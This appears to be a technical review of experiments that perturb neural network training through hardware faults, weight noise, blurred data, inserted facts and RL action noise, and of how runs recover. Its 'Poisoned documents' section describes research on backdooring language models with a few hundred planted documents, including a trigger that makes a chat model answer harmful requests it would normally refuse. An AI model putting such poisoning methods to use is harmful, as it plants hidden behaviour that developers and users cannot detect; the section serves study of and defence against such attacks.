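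If the gradient size stays the same or falls, ΔG is zero and the threshold is infinite, so the detector does not flag even a very large change in the updates. This reduces false alarms, but it makes the detector unsuitable for faults that shrink gradients or change only their direction.

To test the method, the researchers trained all three models for 10,000 steps. They injected a fault about once every 100 steps, for one to five steps at a time, in the two backward routines where faults had done the most damage.

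| Model size | Seeds | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 12 | 3.50 ± 0.002 | 3.61 ± 0.037 | 3.50 ± 0.002 |
| 350 million | 6 | 3.25 ± 0.001 | 3.37 ± 0.024 | 3.25 ± 0.001 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 3.26 ± 0.001 | 3.34 ± 0.005 | 3.26 ± 0.001 |

The faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, measured by when the control runs reached the same loss. That is 30 to 40 steps per fault, at least ten times the length of an average fault. Repeating the flagged steps removed the damage in all three models, and the detector slowed training by about 1 per cent or less.

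Xia and colleagues tested the same approach against their own method and found it less effective. They injected faults at almost every step, in both the forward and backward passes. With ten corrupted numbers at a time, the detector removed only about 40 per cent of the rise in final loss, and it slowed training by 11 to 12 per cent. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, training without protection diverged, while the detector kept the final loss within about 0.005 of the clean run. The detector therefore seems to work best against large errors, as its design suggests.

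The higher overhead may come from shorter training steps. The detector has to examine every weight at each step, no matter how much text the step contains, and Xia and colleagues used about a tenth as many sequences per step.

Repeating a step also works only if the fault does not recur during the repeat. Altenbernd and colleagues switched their faults off during the repeat. With real faults, a repeat may often succeed too. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one defective GPU and got a wrong loss only once. But every fault they found recurred on the same GPU, after anything from seconds to days, so engineers still need to replace the GPU even if a repeat saves the step.

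### Training on faulty machines

Engineers simulated hardware faults in training before they turned to large language models. In 2023, He, Hutton and colleagues studied faults in several kinds of neural network and proposed returning to an earlier state when gradients exceeded a fixed bound. Altenbernd and colleagues object that healthy gradients vary too much in language models for such a bound to work well. More broadly, Ma and colleagues caution that simulated faults may not behave like real ones, a concern that also applies to bit flips.

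Ma and colleagues therefore paired healthy machines with 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests. This gave them realistic faults and an exact baseline for comparison, but they could not control how much error each faulty machine introduced. The machine with the most errors got nearly 3 per cent of the numbers wrong in one part of the forward pass, while some machines made no errors in the same test. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size. Bit flips had a far larger effect, producing gradients of up to 10¹⁹.

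The pretraining loss stayed nearly identical on every machine over 2,500 steps, but the weights drifted away from the control's. The drift rate was similar on most machines, even though the frequency and severity of their errors differed greatly. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate. If so, the amount of drift is a poor measure of how much the faults corrupted the gradients.

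Fine-tuning an existing model was riskier. On a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on several machines. Most of these runs recovered and matched the healthy machine's accuracy of 91 per cent. On one machine, the spike came near the end of training, and the final model answered no questions correctly. That run had few steps left to recover, so the timing of the error may have mattered as much as its size.

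Measuring the faults changed how often they occurred. To locate errors, Ma and colleagues copied results between the paired machines during each step, which left the chips less busy. One machine rarely made errors under this procedure, but it produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared the machines only once per step. Injected faults avoid this problem because the auditor sets their frequency.

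In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 faulty machines to test which training settings make the damage worse. They trained the same model for 5,000 steps on each machine, varying the learning rate and Adam's β₂, and compared the final loss with a healthy machine's.

| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst result on a faulty machine |
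|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | Loss 0.17 per cent higher |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | Loss 0.27 per cent higher |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | Loss 3.08 per cent higher |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | Loss 0.32 per cent higher |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Training diverged |

Altenbernd and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.999, the most sensitive value in this comparison, so their doses might have done less harm at 0.95. Pei and colleagues also found that training was vulnerable during warm-up. At the highest learning rate, one machine's run diverged when it started from scratch. When all the machines started from a healthy checkpoint saved after warm-up, the worst final loss was 0.05 per cent above the healthy one.

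All of these runs used gradient clipping, which did not prevent the divergence. Limiting each gradient separately to ten times its recent typical size did prevent it, and kept the worst loss within 0.83 per cent of the healthy machine's. But the limit also raised the healthy machine's loss slightly, from 2.613 to 2.629. The limit did not help when a faulty machine produced NaNs while training one larger model. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not stop that run from diverging later, because the gradients had already begun to grow.

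These results support the finding that hardware faults can cause lasting damage, but they don't show how much damage to expect from a given injected dose. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests. In their 10,000-step runs, a fault occurred about every two minutes in the smallest model and about every 20 minutes in the largest. ByteDance's figures work out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The gap is smaller for a GPU that is already defective, since its errors can recur within seconds. The stress tests therefore most closely resemble a single-GPU run in which the GPU is defective and stays in use, and they cover only the first tenth of a 100,000-step schedule.

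Real faults also depend on the numbers being multiplied. Lei and colleagues traced one to a matrix multiplication that went wrong only when its inputs were within certain ranges. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), another report on training at ByteDance, describes GPUs that passed general stress tests but failed on particular training data. The engineers dealt with 40 incidents by replaying the exact workload and data that had triggered them. An auditor who flips bits at random steps misses this dependence, but could include it by flipping a bit only when the inputs fall within a chosen range. The fault rate would then change as the model's weights and gradients changed.

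## What happens when the weights are disturbed?

Hardware faults affect the weights through corrupted gradients, but an auditor can also change the weights directly. Kwok and colleagues' spawn-and-perturb experiment is the best-documented audit of this kind. They mostly used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and trained it for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After training, they measured the loss barrier between the perturbed copy of the network and its unperturbed control, which is large if the two reached different solutions.

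### Changing a single weight

Before the first training step, the most extreme test changed a single weight, out of about a million, in one of two identical copies of the network. The change was about a ten-thousandth of the weight's typical starting size, or roughly 0.000008 in a layer with 288 inputs. Both copies then trained on the same images in the same order, but a barrier still separated them at the end.

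The same experiment gave very different results later in training:

| Time of the perturbation | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | A single weight is enough to cause a barrier, and perturbing all the weights by 0.01 per cent of their initial size causes a large one |
| 0.5 per cent of the run | 125 | The same perturbations cause much smaller barriers |
| 2 per cent | 500 | Most of the sensitivity to small perturbations has gone |
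| 50 per cent | 12,500 | Only perturbations of about 10 per cent of the initial size leave a barrier |

The learning rate rose for the first 500 steps and then fell steadily. The network became much more stable while the learning rate was still rising, so a falling learning rate can't explain the early change.

At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation hardly mattered. Gaussian noise and an extra gradient step both caused high barriers, so Kwok and colleagues attribute the early instability to the state of the network. Later, the network tolerated Gaussian noise better than a gradient step of the same size, probably because random noise, unlike a gradient step, falls mostly in directions that barely affect the loss. An auditor who tests a half-trained network only with Gaussian noise could therefore underestimate its sensitivity to an unusual batch.

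### Are the solutions really different?

A barrier can also arise just because the two copies have their neurons in a different order. In an earlier workshop paper, Kwok and colleagues conjectured that a network's sensitivity was related to how easily its neurons could change places. In the later experiments, reordering the neurons to match the two copies did not lower the barriers.

Their search could have missed a better match, but in earlier studies the same method had partly lowered the barriers between networks with different initial weights, so its complete failure here suggests that the copies computed different functions. Two other measurements suggest the same. Angular CKA, which ignores the order of the neurons, was larger for pairs with higher barriers. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the two copies, the more dissimilar pairs gave more accurate predictions, which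 suggests that the copies in those pairs made different mistakes.

This evidence is strongest for ResNets. In the transformers that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned, the search did not move any neurons, so it could not test the explanation. Averaging the outputs of image transformers also showed no such benefit.

### From training noise to a single pulse

In earlier experiments from 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained the two copies with different noise, meaning different batch orders and image alterations. They wanted to know how early they could split the copies and still find no barrier between the finished networks.

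ResNet-20 reached this point 3 per cent of the way through training, and VGG-16, another image classifier, reached it at 1.5 per cent. Two networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset took until 16 and 20 per cent. When the researchers split any of these four networks at the start, some mixtures of the two finished copies did no better than guessing. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort et al., 2020) reported that the barrier fell close to zero if the copies were split after two to five passes through the data.

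Kwok and colleagues compared this continuous noise with a single pulse about as large as the noise in one training step. As one would expect, the pulse caused lower barriers than the continuous noise did. If a pulse that small sends a network to a different solution, ordinary training noise probably would too.

Kwok and colleagues call instability near initialization universal, but "common in larger networks" would be more accurate. Frankle and colleagues had already found that LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, was stable to training noise from the first step. The error of the mixtures rose by less than one percentage point.

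### Warm-up, batch size, Adam and width

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training settings, using three seeds for each.

| Change from the standard setting | Reported effect on stability | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20 per cent of training instead of 2 | More stable | None obvious |
| A wide network with 8 layers instead of 20 | Most stable of the single changes | Depth and width changed together |
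| AdamW instead of SGD | Less stable, with the copies further apart | One learning rate for each optimizer |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | More stable in the main text, less stable in the appendix | 10,000 steps instead of 25,000 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step | Less stable in the main text, slightly more stable in the appendix | 20,000 steps instead of 25,000 |

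The contradictions over batch size and weight decay are in the published paper. Kwok and colleagues repeat the main text's version on their conference poster, so they probably intend that one. Even so, an auditor should not assume that larger batches make training more stable, because the runs with large batches took fewer than half as many steps, which gave the copies less opportunity to diverge.

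The results for warm-up and for the wide, shallow network are clearer. Combining the two changes made training more stable than either alone, but perturbations at initialization still caused barriers. Kwok and colleagues suggest that very wide networks behave more like linear models, whose training is easier to predict. Since their wide network was also shallow, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from width.

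### The distance does not grow exponentially

A simple dynamical model predicts that a small difference between two training runs will grow by the same factor at every step. Their distance after t steps could then be as large as

‖ε‖ × e^(λt)

where ‖ε‖ is the size of the perturbation and λ is the growth rate. If the runs grew apart at this rate, the distance would rise exponentially, and a perturbation a thousand times larger would leave them a thousand times further apart.

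Kwok and colleagues observed neither. In ResNet-20, neither the distance nor the barrier rose exponentially over training, and perturbations of different sizes gave nearly the same curves. They report exact distances for a larger network, ResNet-50, which they pretrained on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 categories) and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They perturbed it at the start of fine-tuning:

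| Size of the perturbation, relative to the initial weights | Final distance between the copies | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per cent | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 per cent | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 per cent | 40.4 | 0.00 |

A thousandfold increase in the perturbation raised the final distance by less than 3 per cent. The smallest perturbation must therefore have grown by a far larger factor than the largest, which can't happen at a constant growth rate. A brief burst of exponential growth that soon levels off would fit these numbers, and it would be hard to see on a plot covering thousands of steps. Kwok and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

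These copies ended far apart without a barrier between them. Among ResNet-20 runs, however, pairs that were further apart tended to have much higher barriers. In the language model MultiBERT, distance and barrier height were almost unrelated on some tasks.

### When longer pretraining reduces stability

Pretrained networks are usually much harder to push into a different solution than randomly initialized ones. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 from checkpoints taken 0.24 per cent and 100 per cent of the way through pretraining. Fine-tuning from the early checkpoint was about as unstable as training from scratch. Perturbations of up to 1 per cent of the initial weights caused almost no barrier when fine-tuning started from the fully pretrained checkpoint. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was also more stable than the reverse.

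Longer pretraining did not always help language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a reproduction of Google's BERT, from checkpoints saved at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks they tried, QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

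OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Among checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, the later ones tended to have higher barriers. The effect also appeared in image models. Of two image transformers of the same size, the one with extra training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times higher.

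Kwok and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the pretraining data made the models brittle. As evidence, they cite MultiBERT's final checkpoint, which was less accurate on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. But both tasks have only two possible answers, and all three checkpoints scored between 44 and 54 per cent, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, reaching 91 per cent on QNLI compared with 84 per cent for the earliest. Greater sensitivity came with better performance here, so an auditor can't assume that a high barrier means a worse model.

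These fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting. The ResNets also differed from the transformers in architecture, tasks and amount of pretraining, so it isn't clear which difference caused the opposite trends.

### Noise, shuffling and resets

The barrier can't show how much damage a network can take and still perform well. An older experiment, in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020), tested this with larger perturbations. It used versions of ResNet-20 that had been pruned, meaning most of their weights had been removed. Pruned networks lose accuracy more visibly when something is wrong with their weights. The researchers set the remaining weights to their values from step 500 or 2,000 of the original run, disturbed them, and trained the network to the end.

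At step 500, the networks tolerated Gaussian noise of up to about 0.5 to 1 times the standard deviation of each layer's initial weights. With more noise, they did no better than if training had restarted from the initial weights. At step 2,000, they tolerated noise of 1 standard deviation well, and with 2 standard deviations they kept some of their advantage over restarting.

The researchers also shuffled the weights, or combined the signs from one step with the magnitudes from another. They measured the size of each perturbation as the standard deviation of the changes it made to the weights:

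| Perturbation at step 500 | Size | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle weights across the whole network | 0.144 | No better than restarting |
| Shuffle weights within each layer | 0.143 | No better than restarting |
| Shuffle weights within each filter (a small group in a layer) | 0.092 | Slightly better |
| Same, but only among weights with the same sign | 0.049 | Much better |
| Keep the signs, return the magnitudes to their initial values | 0.042 | No better than restarting |
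| Keep the magnitudes, return the signs to their initial values | 0.033 | Much better than restarting |

Larger perturbations generally did more harm, with a correlation of −0.67 between size and accuracy at step 500. But restoring the weights' initial magnitudes did as much damage as shuffling a whole layer, with a change less than a third as large. An auditor who uses only random noise would miss this kind of weakness.

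Zhang and colleagues report no delay in recovery from StabilityBench's weight noise, but they don't name the model or the number of seeds. The dose they give could also mean a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.1. GPT-2's weights conventionally start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the noise would be either half or five times that. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found that ResNet-20 could tolerate noise at the smaller ratio but not the larger. The smaller dose is therefore more plausible if Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2, though the two networks may respond differently.

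They report no separate result for layer resets. If a layer's weights still have roughly their initial spread, replacing them with fresh random values changes them by about √2, or 1.4, times their initial standard deviation. A reset also removes everything the layer has learned, whereas noise is added to the existing values. The effect of a reset probably depends on the layer, so an auditor would need to reset several layers in separate runs.

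### Are early or late perturbations worse?

Zhang and colleagues report the most lasting damage from late perturbations, while Kwok and colleagues report it from early ones. The results probably differ partly because the first study measured performance and the second tested whether both copies reached the same solution.

The studies also mean different things by "early". ResNet-20 had lost most of its sensitivity by 2 per cent of the run, but Zhang and colleagues made their earliest perturbations at 10 per cent. Their most damaging perturbations came at 70 to 90 per cent, whereas Kwok and colleagues made none after 50 per cent. The two sets of experiments therefore barely overlap in timing.

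Kwok and colleagues' results partly support the explanation that the two groups measured different things. Their disturbed networks finished with average test accuracies of 88 to 90 per cent in every setting, and barrier height did not correlate with final performance. An early perturbation could thus send a network to a different solution without making it less accurate. These runs had recovered if judged by performance alone, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' account of early perturbations.

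This may not hold for larger perturbations. In the pruned networks, noise at step 500 reduced accuracy more than the same noise at step 2,000, which shows that an early perturbation can cause lasting harm to performance. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim about the end of training, because both steps fall within about the first five passes through the data.

Late perturbations also leave fewer training steps, so two copies have less time to diverge and are more likely to reach the same solution. However, a damaged network also has less time to recover and is more likely to finish with poor performance. Frankle and colleagues tested the first effect with full-length runs and found that neither the shorter training time nor the lower learning rate explained why late copies were stable. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* describes a separate check on drops in the learning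 rate, which also left the pattern unchanged.

Nobody has reported such a test for performance. A calculation suggests that the learning rate could matter a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' language-model runs, where it follows a cosine curve. Ignoring the short warm-up, suppose it falls from 0.0005 to zero over 50,000 steps. Adam normally moves a weight by at most about one learning rate per step, so the sum of the remaining learning rates roughly limits how far a weight can still move.

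| Time of the perturbation | Steps left | Share of the total learning rate left | Furthest a weight can still move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 10 |
| 30 per cent | 70 per cent | 44 per cent | 5.5 |
| 70 per cent | 30 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.5 |
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.02 |

90 per cent of the way through training, Adam could only just undo weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and only if nearly every step moved each weight in the right direction. It could not undo noise of 0.1. This makes a low learning rate a likely reason for late failures in these runs, though it doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, because a network can regain its performance without returning every weight to its old value.

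The explanation may not apply to reinforcement learning (RL). Zhang and colleagues list a single learning rate for each RL algorithm and don't mention decay. They also don't say which tasks or perturbations their timing comparison covered. If late perturbations caused collapse in RL as often as in language models, the lack of remaining steps would be a better explanation than a low learning rate.

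An auditor could separate the two by perturbing a run at 80 per cent and continuing it in three ways: on its normal schedule, for many more steps at the same low learning rate, and for the normal number of steps at a higher one. Each version would need an undisturbed control on the same schedule, because extra steps or a higher learning rate would change performance even without a perturbation.

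## What happens when the data are disturbed?

A network learns from whatever data it receives, so a data perturbation can teach it something as well as damage it. This changes what counts as recovery, which depends on how the experimenter disturbs the data:

- Temporary corruption: the experimenter degrades the data for a while and then restores them. The run has recovered if its performance catches up with the control's.
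- Insertion: the experimenter adds a few specific documents to otherwise normal data. The run has fully recovered only if the model forgets them.
- Lasting change: the data stay different until the end of the run, so the experimenter can only measure how well training copes.

### Blurring images for part of training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based their design on research on kittens, whose sight can be permanently damaged if one eye is covered early in life. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For the first t₀ epochs (passes through the data), they removed fine detail by shrinking every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained on the original images for another 160 epochs, so every network saw the same number of clean images regardless of t₀.

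If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as the control. In a second experiment, the researchers blurred the images for 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was normally still rising fast, and little or none when it began later in training. They called the sensitive phase a critical learning period.

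The kind of corruption also mattered:

| Corruption at the start of training | Effect after the clean data returned |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Large lasting loss of accuracy |
| Random noise in place of every image | Smaller lasting loss |
| Upside-down images | Almost none |
| Labels swapped between categories | Almost none |

Random noise did less harm than blur, even though it destroys more information. The researchers suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail. An auditor therefore can't judge how harmful a data perturbation will be by how much information it removes.

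To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights alter the network's predictions. They estimated its total as

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where x is an image, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. In normal training this total rose steeply and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. Blurred training concentrated the information in the upper layers, where it stayed if the blur lasted too long. This fits their view that the network loses its ability to reorganize, but two curves that rise and fall together don't establish the cause.

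### Is the damage permanent?

The networks saw equal numbers of clean images, but at different learning rates. The rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3 per cent per epoch, including during the blur:

| Epochs of blur | Learning rate when clean images returned, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent |
| 40 | 30 per cent |
| 60 | 16 per cent |
| 100 | 5 per cent |
| 140 | 1.4 per cent |

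After 100 epochs of blur, the network's learning rate, summed over the next 160 epochs, was only a twentieth of the control's. To address this, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate of 0.001 and found a similar critical period over a longer timescale, so the falling rate can't be the whole explanation. But 0.001 is a fiftieth of the original starting rate, and a higher rate might have allowed the network to recover.

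Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. He first reproduced the critical period, then almost closed the gap in accuracy by resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the clean images returned. Higher restart rates gave better results. After 20 or 40 epochs of blur, restarting at 0.001 made the final accuracy worse, because the original schedule would still have been at about 0.05 or 0.03.

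A reset also eliminated the lasting harm to networks that had first trained on only 1,000 images, or 2 per cent of the dataset. Without a reset, starting on this small subset did more lasting harm than the image corruptions, even though the 1,000 images were clean.

Pawlak doesn't state how many seeds he used, but his results are good evidence against the original claim that no amount of further training can overcome the damage. They don't make the original experiment a failed audit, because the learning-rate schedule is part of the training algorithm and the networks did not recover under the original schedule. A high learning rate may also overwrite much of what a network has learned, so the reset shows that accuracy can return, but not that the network returns to the control's solution.

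*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found no critical period for language learning unless the researchers made the networks less able to change partway through training. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) accepts that critical periods exist but notes that earlier studies offer no systematic way to identify one during a training run.

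### Damage that overall accuracy hides

Whether blur seems helpful can also depend on the test images. An earlier study used a neural network to argue that blurred vision in infancy helps people learn to recognize faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the simulations with the same network and data but found no advantage in starting with blurred images. They explain that training at several resolutions helps a classifier that is tested at several resolutions. A network can therefore score better on blurred test images without processing sharp ones any better.

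*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) gives a clearer case of hidden damage. The researchers trained networks with two image inputs and blurred one of them early in training. After the blur ended, the networks still relied mainly on the other input. Their accuracy fell much less than their use of the blurred input, because the other input could compensate. An auditor who measured only accuracy would see a mild effect and miss the lasting failure to use the input that had been blurred.

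Damage can also be confined to some categories. Pawlak blurred the images in only one, two or five of the ten categories and later restored them. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the networks often confused the affected categories with others. When he had blurred five categories, the networks confused those with the five clean ones but did not confuse the clean ones with each other. He reports that resetting the learning rate was less effective against this kind of damage. An audit of temporary corruption should therefore report accuracy for each category as well as the average.

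### Inserting a new fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the models could not have seen the facts before. They then resumed pretraining from checkpoints of the language model OLMo, with its original data, optimizer state and learning-rate schedule, and inserted the passages:

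- 40 passages appeared once.
- 40 appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart.
- 40 appeared ten times at the same intervals, in a different paraphrase each time.

Each passage came with 15 test sentences whose last words depended on its facts. Five were copied from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several facts. At every step, the researchers recorded the log probability the model gave to the correct ending.

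This log probability rose soon after each insertion and then declined. It did not peak immediately, because Adam's average gradient keeps part of a batch's influence for many steps, so the researchers looked for the peak within 50 steps. They measured retention as the share of the gain that was left t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first insertion) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first insertion)

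R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the gain has gone. Plotted against the logarithm of time, it fell in nearly a straight line:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting therefore slows but does not stop. The paper calls this a power law because when the log probability falls this way, the probability falls as a power of time.

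The model with 7 billion weights, resumed after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, gave these results:

| Test sentences | a, identical copies | Tokens until the gain is gone, identical copies | a, paraphrases | Tokens until the gain is gone, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 100 billion | 0.21 | 230 billion |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 95 billion | 0.23 | 87 billion |
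| Combining facts | 0.20 | 210 billion | 0.15 | 760 billion |

The token counts are extrapolations. The researchers followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the insertions, while 100 billion tokens is roughly 25,000 steps at about 4.2 million tokens per step. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight for that long.

Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster, and the two groups ended at a similar level. However, in the table, the estimated time until the model loses all of its gain on paraphrased sentences is slightly longer for identical copies. At the latest checkpoint, after 1.5 trillion tokens, the model also forgot combined facts more slowly if it had seen identical copies.

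The amount of earlier pretraining made little difference to how much the model gained from each insertion. The latest checkpoint seemed to forget identical copies more slowly, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the checkpoints at the same learning rate. As with the blurred images, the apparent effect of timing came largely from the learning rate.

Chang and colleagues also found much faster forgetting with smaller batches. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated time to complete forgetting fell from the 100 billion tokens in the table to about 3 billion. But each step used a sixteenth as many tokens, and measured in steps, the estimate fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Batch size may not explain even that smaller drop, because they also reset the optimizer state in the small-batch runs, and each inserted passage made up a larger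 share of its batch.

Their measure of retention has no undisturbed control, so it may include ordinary drift in the log probabilities. They also did not test whether a model could state the fact in its own output, which requires the fact's probability to be high enough, not just to have increased.

### Later work on learned facts

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model retain a fact well enough to use it. The researchers inserted paraphrases of four texts from the dataset by Chang and colleagues while training a model with about a billion weights. Software adjusted the number of paraphrases based on the model's score on a knowledge test. The researchers chose a target score of 0.08 after preliminary experiments on how the score related to correct answers. The final model had acquired the knowledge. This approach can show how much repetition a model needs to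 keep a fact, but not how quickly it forgets one without further repetition.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked real facts instead of inserting new ones. It tested a model with about a billion weights every 20,000 steps. The model learned and forgot facts throughout training, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. The number of times a fact appeared in the data did not fully explain whether the model learned it. Chang and colleagues had suggested that a model can learn a fact only if the fact appears again before the gain from its previous appearance has disappeared. These results don't refute that, but they suggest that repetition is only part of the explanation.

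Better test material could help auditors tell whether a model has learned a fact or only memorized a sentence. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides web-style documents about invented events, with questions about them, that auditors can use for this check. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains models on artificial biographies in which the model can predict certain words only if it knows the facts about that person.

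### Poisoned documents

A poisoned document is one that somebody plants in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to study how many such documents are needed to do this. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

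The models did not learn the behaviour from 100 poisoned documents, but models of all four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, learned it from 250 or 500. After the trigger, the perplexity of their output rose by more than 200, well above the increase of 50 that the researchers counted as success. Each model had trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

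For this kind of perturbation, the number of documents measures the dose better than their share of the data does. But the experiment tested no counts between 100 and 250 documents, so the exact threshold could vary with model size.

These 72 models could not show whether the behaviour fades, because the poisoned documents were scattered throughout training. To test that, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data, even though the trigger had at first worked almost every time in each model.

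In another test, they poisoned the model just before the end of its normal pretraining. During the remaining clean steps, the trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as memory of the inserted facts did. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which may have slowed the fading. All the pretraining tests of fading used a single model size, so they can't show whether larger models retain such behaviour longer.

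Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, and a trigger that made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the trigger's success to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. They equate these 100,000 examples to 32,000 steps, but at their stated batch size of 32, that would be about 3,100 steps.

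Training that directly contradicted the hidden behaviour seemed to work faster. About 100 examples of answering in English cut the success rate of a German trigger to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. These examples were a simple stand-in for safety training, and the researchers say they have not established whether poisoned behaviour would survive the fuller training developers give a model before release.

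Ordinary measures of performance hardly changed. After one Pythia model trained on five poisoned batches and then on clean data for 995 steps, the trigger still worked some of the time, but the model's accuracy on eight standard tests differed from the original model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. An auditor who used only those tests would have concluded that the run was undisturbed.

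The average loss can be just as uninformative. Suppose 0.00016 per cent of the tokens in a held-out text follow the trigger, and the model's loss on those tokens is 3 higher than normal. The average loss rises by only 0.0000016 × 3, or about 0.000005, which is a hundredth of the largest difference Xia and colleagues found between the final losses of their clean runs.

To detect the behaviour, an auditor has to test the model with the trigger present. This is easy in an audit because she knows what she inserted. An engineer who suspects that somebody has poisoned the data doesn't know which trigger to test.

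### Noise on actions and observations

Zhang and colleagues tested a lasting change in RL by adding random noise to the agents' actions. PPO's performance deteriorated for as long as the noise continued, while SAC and TD3 kept learning stably. As with the learning-rate spike, they don't report the returns or the number of seeds.

The effect of a lasting disturbance in RL can grow even if the noise stays the same, because the agent collects its own training data. For example, if noise makes a simulated robot fall more often, its next batch of experience contains more falls and less successful running. Training on that batch can make the policy worse, which makes the following batch worse too.

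SAC and TD3 store up to a million past actions, which protects them from a brief disturbance but helps less against lasting noise. If noise begins 30 per cent of the way through a million-step run, 70 per cent of the stored experience is noisy by the end. In a three-million-step run with noise from step 900,000, noisy experience has replaced all the clean experience by step 1.9 million. If SAC and TD3 also withstood the noise in runs of that length, the clean data stored before it began can't be the whole reason.

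The TD3 agents may already have adapted to noise, because TD3's standard settings add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action during training, where the largest possible action is usually 1. StabilityBench describes its own noise as N(0, 0.05), which is ambiguous: the standard deviation is 0.05 if that figure is the standard deviation, or 0.22 if it is the variance. The smaller value would raise the standard deviation of TD3's total noise only from 0.10 to 0.11, while the larger would raise it to 0.24, a much harder test.

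PPO and SAC also choose their actions partly at random, but they adjust the amount of randomness as they learn. To compare the doses fairly, an auditor would need to record how random each policy was before the disturbance.

The effect of action noise could also depend on which action the software records. If it stores the action the robot carried out, SAC and TD3 can still learn correctly what that action led to. If it stores the action the policy chose, the same recorded action appears to have different results each time. PPO faces a further difficulty because its updates rely on the probability its policy gave to each action, and the added noise is not part of that policy. The preprint doesn't specify which action StabilityBench stores.

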